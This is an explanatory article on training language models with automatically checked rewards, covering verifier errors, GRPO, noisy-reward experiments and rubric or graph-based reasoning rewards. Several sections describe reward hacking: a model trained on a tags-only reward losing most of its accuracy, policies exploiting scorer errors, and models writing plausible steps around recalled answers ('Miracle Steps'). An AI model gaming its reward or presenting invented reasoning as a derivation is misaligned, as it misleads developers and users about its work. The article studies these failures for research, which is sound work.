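# Training language models on automatically extracted metrics, and how models game them

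## How software turns a model's text into a training reward

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to make its responses useful or correct. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model writes a response, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a rule for producing a response to each prompt.

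A training run needs far too many rewards for people to supply them all. The run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each, for a total of more than nine million responses in a single pass through the questions. Software therefore does much of the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response and returns the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such programs, the name comes from a training recipe, Tülu 3, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular.

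A program cannot directly compare a free-text response with an answer key, so it must first extract the parts it can compare. An extraction pipeline is software that extracts these parts and computes a score from them. The verifier is the whole system that assigns a response its reward, including the extractor and any language model used as a judge.

### From text to a number

An extraction pipeline has five stages, though a simple one may perform several in a single line of code. It first splits the response into segments, such as sentences, or reasoning and final answer. It then extracts items from the segments and normalises them so that differences in spacing or notation do not affect the comparison. Next, it compares each item with a reference, such as an answer key, or with evidence, such as an encyclopaedia. Finally, it combines the results into one number.

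The simplest case is a mathematics problem with one answer. The prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that the software can search for. The program finds the box, extracts the string, strips the formatting and compares the result with the answer key. One of the checkers audited in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) first checks whether the two strings are identical, then compares the answers as numbers with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, then uses an algebra package to test whether the two expressions are equal. A reward computed this way is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it.

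A biography has no single answer to box. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split it into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and check every statement against Wikipedia. The score of a response y is the share of its facts that the source supports:

f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)

ChatGPT's biographies at the time contained about 35 facts each and scored 58% on average when human annotators checked them. The formula measures precision, the share of the model's claims that are supported. It ignores recall, how much of what a good biography should contain is there, so a model can raise its score by writing less, as Min and colleagues point out. They built the metric to evaluate models, but it could easily be used to train them too. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann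 (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do much the same job, since both score the quality of generated text.

Radiology reports need more structured items. *RadGraph* (2021) provides a scheme for turning a chest X-ray report into a graph, and a model trained on radiologists' annotations to do it. *Error Correction in Radiology Reports* (2024) lists the scheme's four types of entity (anatomy, and observations that are definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent) and three types of relation ("suggestive of", "located at" and "modify"). From the phrase "small opacity in the left lung", the model should extract two observations, "small" and "opacity", and two pieces of anatomy, "left" and "lung". It should also record that "small" modifies "opacity", "left" modifies "lung", and the opacity is located at the lung. The score compares the graph of the generated report with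 that of a reference report, commonly by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) turned RadGraph into a training reward. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds other checks before it. A response without the required tags gets zero reward, a second term scores how closely the regions that the model marks on the image match the true ones, and the score for findings counts only if that spatial match passes a test.

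Software can treat a chain of reasoning in the same way. It splits the argument into steps, makes each step a node, and draws an edge wherever one step depends on another. It then scores this reasoning graph, for example by the share of steps that follow from their premises. A reward for the steps or reasons that lead to an answer is called a process reward.

### Where errors enter

The true reward is the quality that designers want, such as correct mathematics, true biographies or X-ray reports that a doctor can rely on. Usually no program can compute it, so the pipeline returns a number called the proxy reward instead. When rewards are pass-or-fail, the two can differ in two ways. A false positive is a bad response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a good response that it rejects. If r* is the true reward and r the proxy, the false-positive rate is P(r = 1 | r* = 0), the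 share of bad responses that pass, and the false-negative rate is P(r = 0 | r* = 1), the share of good responses that fail.

These rates depend on how the designers define r*. Gupta and Joshi observe that accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is correct if the designers want right answers, but a false positive if they want valid reasoning. Two people who define r* differently can therefore find different error rates for the same checker on the same responses.

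Errors enter through the reference, the extraction and the checker. (Gupta and Joshi add a fourth entrance, access that lets the policy alter the grading software, but that is tampering and does not work through what the model writes.)

References are not fully reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model's wrong answers were used as deliberately bad labels. About 16.4% of these answers were in fact correct, but had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the test for equivalence had failed. Encyclopaedias can also be flawed references. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 statements by the search product Perplexity AI that annotators had marked as unsupported, and attributed one of those labels to an inconsistency in Wikipedia and three to mistakes by the annotators.

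Extraction can go wrong even when the item is a single number. A small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote 500 solutions to school mathematics problems. A stronger language model read each one for its final answer and judged 140 correct. An extractor that looked only inside the answer tags requested in the prompt produced mostly false negatives, crediting 44 of the 140 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones. One that accepted the right number anywhere in the text produced mostly false positives, crediting 135 correct solutions and 57 wrong ones. Taking the last number in the response worked best, with 128 correct solutions and 5 wrong. For more complex items, the extractor is itself a model that makes mistakes. The RadGraph model reached an F1 of 0.82 on relations in one collection of reports and 0.73 in another, and its mistakes carry over into any reward built on its output.

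The checker comes last. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical value, so every rejection was a false negative, and ran the rewrites through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In one configuration of a popular library, spacing and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. The checker with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand also accepted wrong answers. When the reference was 10,000 or larger, it accepted every off-by-one answer it could read, such as 10,001 for 10,000. Xin did not train any models, so the results do not show what a policy would learn from these checkers.

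When rule-based checkers grade responses written by models, they err mostly by rejecting correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these checkers on mathematics and found precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%. The responses they passed were almost always correct, but they failed about one correct response in seven. For example, a rule that does not convert units will reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours".

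### From the number to a change in the model

A common way to turn rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The trainer samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, the verifier scores each, and every response receives an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) / std

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The squared deviations average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by it gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation would get ±0.87.) The update then makes the first two responses more probable and the other two less probable. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a response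 gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in an accepted solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

Suppose the second response is wrong and the verifier accepted it by mistake. Its advantage is still +1, because the formula uses r, not r*, so training reinforces it as strongly as the correct response beside it. If the third response was right but used notation the verifier could not parse, its advantage is still −1, and training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. It depends partly on whether a false positive is exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to produce it.

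A verifier's mistake affects training more when successes are rare. If the verifier accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If that acceptance is a mistake, the group's entire contribution to the update pushes the model towards the wrong response.

When all rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, whether all the responses passed or all failed. *DAPO* (2025), a training system that modifies GRPO, drops such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Unanimous groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives their probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of passing and G is the group size. That is about 66% for groups of eight on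 a problem the policy passes one time in twenty. Across the 215,608 problems of a large mathematics dataset, Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44%. They also prove that for pass-or-fail rewards the size of the update scales with the group's standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k responses pass, so an even split moves the model most. Once every response satisfies a proxy, the proxy therefore no longer influences the policy, however bad the responses are by the true reward.

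### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong. Write J₁(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

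J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true reward 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true reward 2).

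Skalse and colleagues then prove that when the set contains every policy, including those that act at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Language models sample their words at random, so by this standard nearly every extracted reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is strict, since a single bad pair of policies makes a reward hackable even if training would never move from one to the other.

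Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises during training while the true reward stalls or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true reward to drop below that of a base policy chosen for comparison. Both definitions reflect Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism for language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality, but continued optimisation drives the policy towards unusual outputs on which the two no longer agree. The problem is older than RLVR. Gehrmann recalls that text generators trained on word overlap with a reference text produced high-scoring text that was not fluent.

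In one very small run, the same Qwen model received school mathematics problems with the instruction to put its final answer inside a pair of tags, and its reward depended only on the tags. Format compliance, the share of responses with the tags in place, rose from 0.438 to 0.967 within 20 training steps and then to 1.000. Accuracy, judged by the last number in each response, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 over those 20 steps and ended at 0.025. By then the responses in almost every group earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and training could not restore accuracy. In a companion run, a reward that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3 raised both, format from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. These are single runs on 100 training problems, and another random seed would change the figures, but a loss of nearly nine tenths of the accuracy is hard to attribute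 to chance.

The dispute is about pipelines that track something of value, since hardly anyone would train a model for mathematics on tags alone. One view is that imperfect automatic checks are good enough, because most of their errors slow learning without misdirecting it. Another is that rewarding only the answer lets a model guess or invent its reasons, so training must score the reasoning too. A third is that developers should use extracted metrics only for diagnosis and keep them out of the reward, so that they remain useful as measurements.

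## The view that imperfect automatic checks are good enough

People who hold this view accept that automatic checks make mistakes, but argue that most of these mistakes do little harm. They therefore still see a check as a good training signal if it costs almost nothing, needs no human labels and applies the same rule to every response. A learned reward model (a neural network that predicts human ratings) can also score millions of responses, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. A rule that compares two numbers leaves less to exploit. Rule-based answer checkers also rarely accept a wrong answer.

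Some early claims went further than calling imperfect checks good enough. According to Gupta and Joshi, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 chose rule-based rewards because they considered them resistant to hacking, and the developers of PRIME, a method for rewarding reasoning steps, called exact matching of answers unhackable. In a survey of reinforcement learning methods, Srivastava and Aggarwal presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, arguing that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Current defenders of the view argue more narrowly that many of a checker's errors are random from the policy's standpoint, and that training averages out random errors.

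### Why random errors should only slow learning

Let p be the checker's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on its topic, wording or format. A correct response then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − n, and an incorrect one with probability p. Since the true reward r* is either 1 or 0, one line covers both cases:

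E[r | r*] = p + (1 − p − n) r*

GRPO then subtracts the group mean, whose expected value contains the same p, so p cancels and the expected deviation is

E[r − mean(r)] = J (r* − mean(r*)), where J = 1 − p − n.

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the rate at which the checker passes good responses minus the rate at which it passes bad ones.

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of incorrect responses (p = 0.05) and rejects 20% of correct ones (n = 0.20). Correct responses then get an average reward of 0.80 and incorrect ones 0.05, a difference (J) of 0.75. If half the group is correct, the expected mean is 0.425, so correct responses deviate from it by +0.375 on average and incorrect ones by −0.375. With a perfect checker, the deviations would be +0.5 and −0.5. On average, training with the imperfect checker still reinforces correct responses and discourages incorrect ones, but three quarters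 as strongly, so it should need about a third more steps.

When J = 0, the checker passes good and bad responses at the same rate, so its rewards carry no information about correctness. When J is below zero, it passes bad responses at a higher rate than good ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Developers who know both error rates can also undo the distortion, because (r − p)/J equals the true reward on average. However, dividing by a small J magnifies the randomness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, added two corrections for known error rates to GRPO and found that both improved reasoning under artificial and real verifier noise.

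Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the argument from one update to a whole training run. Let b be the probability that the policy answers a given problem incorrectly. In their simplest model, with very small updates, b changes at the rate

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether b falls or rises. If J is above zero, b falls towards zero however noisy the checker is, and noise affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". The model also requires b to start below 1, since a policy that never solves a problem gives training nothing to reinforce.

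GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so noise does not slow learning by exactly the factor J = 1 − p − n. With a false positive rate of p = 0.05 and a false negative rate of n = 0.20, the expected gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses is 76% of its noise-free size when half the responses are correct, 68% when one in ten is correct, and 50% when nine in ten are.

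Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, randomly altering the unit tests' verdicts to set the error rate, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
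|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The results follow the order of J, and the direction changes at the boundary the theory predicts. But no noisy run had caught up when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open where longer runs would have ended.

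The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, and σ may explain why. At a success rate of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.56 for the checker that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives, though these figures are rough because success rates vary between problems. When most responses are wrong, false positives let many wrong responses pass, so a correct response stands out less in its group. This favours rule-based answer checkers, which mostly make false negatives.

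Noise can also change where training ends up. Many training runs penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, b settles at an intermediate value that depends on J, so extra training cannot fully make up for a noisy checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with this penalty in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have occurred because the study did not use clipping, the usual cap on how far one update can move the policy.

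### Experiments with flipped rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give the view its clearest experimental support in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes. Each time a problem came up, they either inverted every test result for all 16 responses, with a chosen probability, or left them all unchanged.

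Averaged over two late checkpoints, the model trained on clean rewards scored 0.890. Runs with flip rates up to 20% came within one percentage point of that, and the run at 30% scored about two points lower. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best scores fell by 8 points at a 40% flip rate and by 30 points at 50%. A smaller check on graduate-level science questions, with one run each, gave 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% flips.

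The J argument explains why this kind of noise is mild. Inverting a whole group turns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 0, 0, 1 and 1, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability f, an advantage of A becomes (1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A on average. A 20% flip rate therefore leaves 60% of the original advantage, and a 30% rate leaves 40%. At 50% nothing should remain, yet the model still improved from 0.487 to 0.599. It could have learned something just from the penalty for failing to put the code in a marked block, a part of the reward that Plesner and colleagues had left uncorrupted.

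Flipping single responses does more damage than flipping whole groups. At a 10% rate, single-response flips lowered the best score of Qwen3 8B by 3.6 points and that of a second model, GLM4 9B, by 3.9, while whole-group flips lowered them by 0.9 and 0.5. The single-response figures come from only one or two runs per model, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a difference. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response has an advantage of 2.65 under a perfect checker. With 10% whole-group flips, its average advantage is 2.12, exactly 80% of that. With 10% single-response flips, it is about 1.86, because one undeserved pass elsewhere in the group cuts it to 1.73. J is 0.8 in both cases, so J alone does not determine how much damage noise will do. Real checkers probably fall between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's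 failures on eight responses to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may account for some of it.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a similar tolerance for wrong rewards in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with a reward of 1 for a boxed answer that matched the key, then flipped the rewards for all responses to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed when rewards were flipped on 50% of questions.

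Lv and colleagues chose not to flip the rewards of single responses because they expected this only to slow training. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the losses that Plesner and colleagues measured, but the training methods may explain the disagreement. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward, so a wrong reward for one response does not directly lower the scores of the other responses to the same question.

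Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions. J was 0.4, which predicts slower learning but no collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to weaker reasoning ability from pretraining, since the model also did poorly with clean rewards. They argue that nobody would use such a model for reasoning anyway, but developers still cannot tell in advance how much noise a new model will tolerate.

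### Errors that repeat

The wrong rewards in all these experiments are random, whereas real checkers make the same errors repeatedly. A test suite that misses a bug passes the same buggy program every time, so more training does not average the error out.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. The original tests determined the rewards for one copy, and the extra tests determined them for the other. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 problems they had not trained on.

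The copy that trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. On the new problems, it finished only 0.20 points behind the other copy, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points. Two other model families also stayed within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand. An audit of all 2,821 apparently undeserved rewards found that about 48% had gone to programs that were wrong. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests or disagreements about what the problem asked for.

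The policy apparently did not learn to target these rewards. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat during training and did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. On the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they receive the same advantage, so the comparison does not favor the wrong one.

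This result supports the view that imperfect checks are good enough, but not the usual argument that their errors average out, because these errors did not average out and were still harmless. It is also a weak test of harm, since both copies improved by less than three points on the new MBPP problems, which left little improvement for a bad reward to reduce. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

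Answer checkers for mathematics also repeat their errors, mostly in the other direction. In Xin's audit of 307,420 verdicts, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they compared. A published error rate for one configuration may therefore not hold for another.

If a checker never passed a wrong answer, J would equal the share of correct answers it accepts. Training with the worst configuration in the audit, at 53.8%, would then be little more than half as fast as with the best, at 95.2%. That calculation probably exaggerates the slowdown, because Xin rewrote the reference answers systematically and a model does not use every notation equally often. A model can also adapt to the checker. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to box their answers to pass a checker, which raises the reward without making the mathematics worse. Adapting does not help when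 the checker cannot parse the answer key, because every response to that problem fails and the model learns nothing from it.

False negatives of this kind measurably harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. In the same work, using a small language model to recheck rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. The run without rechecking learned more slowly at first and also finished with a lower score, so saying that this kind of error "only slows learning" understates the harm within a training run of normal length.

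### When a random reward seems to work

In the experiments so far, a reward counts as good if the model's score rises. A group at the University of Washington showed that this test can be unreliable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by a contributor to the study, gives earlier figures of 15.8 points for random rewards, 19.8 for rewarding any boxed answer and 21.2 for rewarding only incorrect answers. Under the J argument, random rewards should produce no systematic gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers should lower accuracy.

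Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** The Washington group points to the cap on how far one update can change the probability of each token. With random rewards the pushes should cancel, but the cap can leave a small push towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and doing so more often helps it on these problems.
- **Contamination.** Another group suspects that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, against 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
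- **Model strength.** A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so none of them is conclusive. The Washington group's own results are consistent with the first two explanations, since the gains largely disappeared on the more recent AIME 2025 competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

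The dispute affects much of the evidence for tolerance to noise, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, less than two points below the run with 40% of rewards flipped. The score later fell as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. The starting score of 5% looks artificially low, since Huang and colleagues measured 64.6% for the base model on the same benchmark. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

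Lv and colleagues' run with 50% flips also had random rewards, and it failed, which is some evidence against dismissing their result altogether. At 40% flips J is only 0.2, but that remaining signal seems to be why the model learned in that run and not at 50%.

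## The view that the reasoning must be scored, not only the answer

The experiments on noisy rewards measured success by final answers or unit tests. Some researchers reject that standard because, they argue, a reward that depends only on the answer is the same for a derivation, a lucky guess and a remembered result, so training does not favour the derivation. They count a right answer with unsound reasoning as a false positive, which better answer checking cannot fix.

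Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a problem and four reach the right answer. In one of the four, the policy derives the answer, and in the other three it recalls the answer and fills in plausible steps. GRPO gives all four an advantage of +1, so three quarters of the positive advantage goes to recall. This error is systematic, so more training does not average it out.

Defenders of scoring only the answer can reply that recall fails on new problems, so sound reasoning should earn more reward over a large and varied training set. This reply is weaker the more often a model can reach right answers without sound reasoning.

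### Miracle Steps

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for such routes in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model they had trained for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail outcome reward. Four annotators read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted the right answers with unsound reasoning into six types.

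| Type | What the solution does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Applies an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to work, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares the rule true for all | 21 |
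| Miracle Steps | Jumps to a correct expression without a valid derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes something convenient that happens to hold, such as that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A Miracle Step is more serious than a sign error that cancels out. The sign error may occur in an otherwise good solution, but a Miracle Step replaces the part of the solution that mattered. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that both led to contradictions, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1 before stating that it was the only solution.

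To find out where such answers come from, Yuan and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 top candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems with Miracle Steps the figure was 83%, against 63% for the other types of unsound solution. Blind guessing cannot explain these rates, because answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

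Yuan and colleagues think that the model memorised some answers during pretraining, but they call the link correlational. The model might also narrow down an answer from partial knowledge of the problem. Which route it takes matters little for the argument about rewards, because both yield the right answer without the derivation, and an answer-only reward reinforces both.

Larger models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Yuan and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never soundly. On these problems, they counted unsound solutions in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, because they chose these problems for the small model's unsound solutions.

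### Training on a rubric

Yuan and colleagues replaced the answer reward with a process reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of failure. A rubric might require the solution to check the domain of a function, or to show how each step follows from the last. A second small model, the rubric reward model, reads the problem, rubric and response, then writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. It learned to score responses by imitating Gemini's scores.

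The score tracks soundness, though not perfectly. False positives made up 98.2% of responses that scored 0 and 17.6% of those that scored 10, so about one in six responses with full marks was still unsound. The rubric model detected false positives with an F1 of 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a language model prompted with a list of the six types and 0.381 for a general-purpose scorer of reasoning steps, a kind of scorer that policies can learn to game.

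The main result uses Verified Pass@N. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled responses has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires a judge, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, to accept the reasoning in that response. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% (8 problems) for the model trained on answers and 62.6% (about 19 problems) for the model trained on rubrics.

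The measure shows what a model can do at least once, which can be far from what it usually does. If a model solves a problem soundly with probability q on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.001 and N = 1,024, this is 64%, so a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts adds nearly two thirds of a point to the expected total. A large N also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because one wrongly accepted response is enough for a problem to count as solved. Gemini's verdicts had an F1 of 0.90 against those of human experts, so it probably made some mistakes of this kind for both models.

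Rubric training also beat answer-only training on all four benchmarks at every N below a thousand attempts. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. They deny that the extra length is reward hacking, because longer responses were less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). However, the policy was rewarded with the rubric model's score, and the correlation with Gemini's verdict does not show how that score varied with length.

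The comparison also mixes two changes. The rubric-trained model was scored on its reasoning and had guidance from a much larger model, while the other model was told only whether its answer was right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two, since having Gemini score every step directly would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the rubric model's training scores and judged the results, though in a manual check its verdicts did not favour the rubric-trained model. The experiment is still good evidence that scoring the reasoning can make it sounder, at least by Gemini's standards, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain a scorer that needs less compute would achieve. Rubric judges can also be gamed, a problem better discussed alongside stronger judges.

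### Extracting a reasoning graph

A rubric score comes from a model's overall reading of a solution. Another approach extracts the solution's individual claims and the links between them as a graph, from which software can compute a score. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this for logic puzzles. Their main example is Tents, in which the solver places tents beside trees on a grid so that no two tents touch and each row and column has a given number of tents.

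The pipeline splits the model's reasoning into sentences, then extracts claims in two ways. One extractor matches fixed text patterns, and a language model then fills in missing details. In parallel, a language model looks for claims without using patterns, to catch those the patterns miss. The pipeline merges the two lists. A language model then checks the claims, in batches of 200, against the sentences they came from and discards any that the text does not support. The result is a list of claims, such as "row 3, column 4 holds a tent", in the order they appear in the reasoning.

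The pipeline then links the claims. For each claim, a language model receives the reasoning up to that point and all earlier claims, and looks for one rule that explains how the claim follows from them. If the model finds a rule, the pipeline draws an edge from each premise to the claim, inserting a placeholder for any premise missing from the reasoning. If the model finds no rule, the claim counts as simply stated. The pipeline links a repeated claim to its previous occurrence.

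Finally, a program compares the claims with an executable version of the puzzle. It can check a tent's position against the solution and a statement about a row's count against the clues. It skips claims that depend on the state of a half-filled board, which average less than 15% of the total. No program checks the graph's edges, which are inferences that a language model has attributed to the text.

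Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 of these inferences by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. Their standard was strict: a single missing premise made an inference wrong, and most of the errors were of this kind. These errors matter more if a reward depends on individual links than if it depends on the overall shape of the graph.

### The efficiency score

The score that Berdoz and colleagues compute from the graph measures how concentrated the reasoning is. They divide one unit of flow equally among the claims that have no premises. Each claim passes its flow in equal shares to the claims that follow from it, until the flow reaches claims from which nothing follows. Dividing the flow through each claim by the sum over all claims gives shares p that sum to 1. Their entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is low when most of the flow passes through a few claims and high when it spreads over many.

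With V as the number of claims in the graph and C as the number in the minimal statement of the solution, the efficiency score is

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

Suppose a graph has 16 claims, the solution needs 4, and the entropy is log 8, as it would be if the flow were spread evenly over 8 claims. In base 2, the logarithms of 16, 4 and 8 are 4, 2 and 3, so η = (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. η would be 0 if the flow were spread evenly over all 16 claims, and 1 if the entropy were log 4, as it would be for an even spread over 4.

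Across 85 solved Tents puzzles, η had a modest correlation of +0.368 with claim accuracy, the share of checkable claims that were true, and accounted for about 14% of its variation. (Elsewhere in the paper the correlation is 0.33.) The number of claims predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of −0.666, but mainly because harder puzzles produce larger graphs and more errors. In a small comparison on puzzles of the same sizes, η averaged 0.055 across 10 failed attempts and 0.127 across 35 successful ones.

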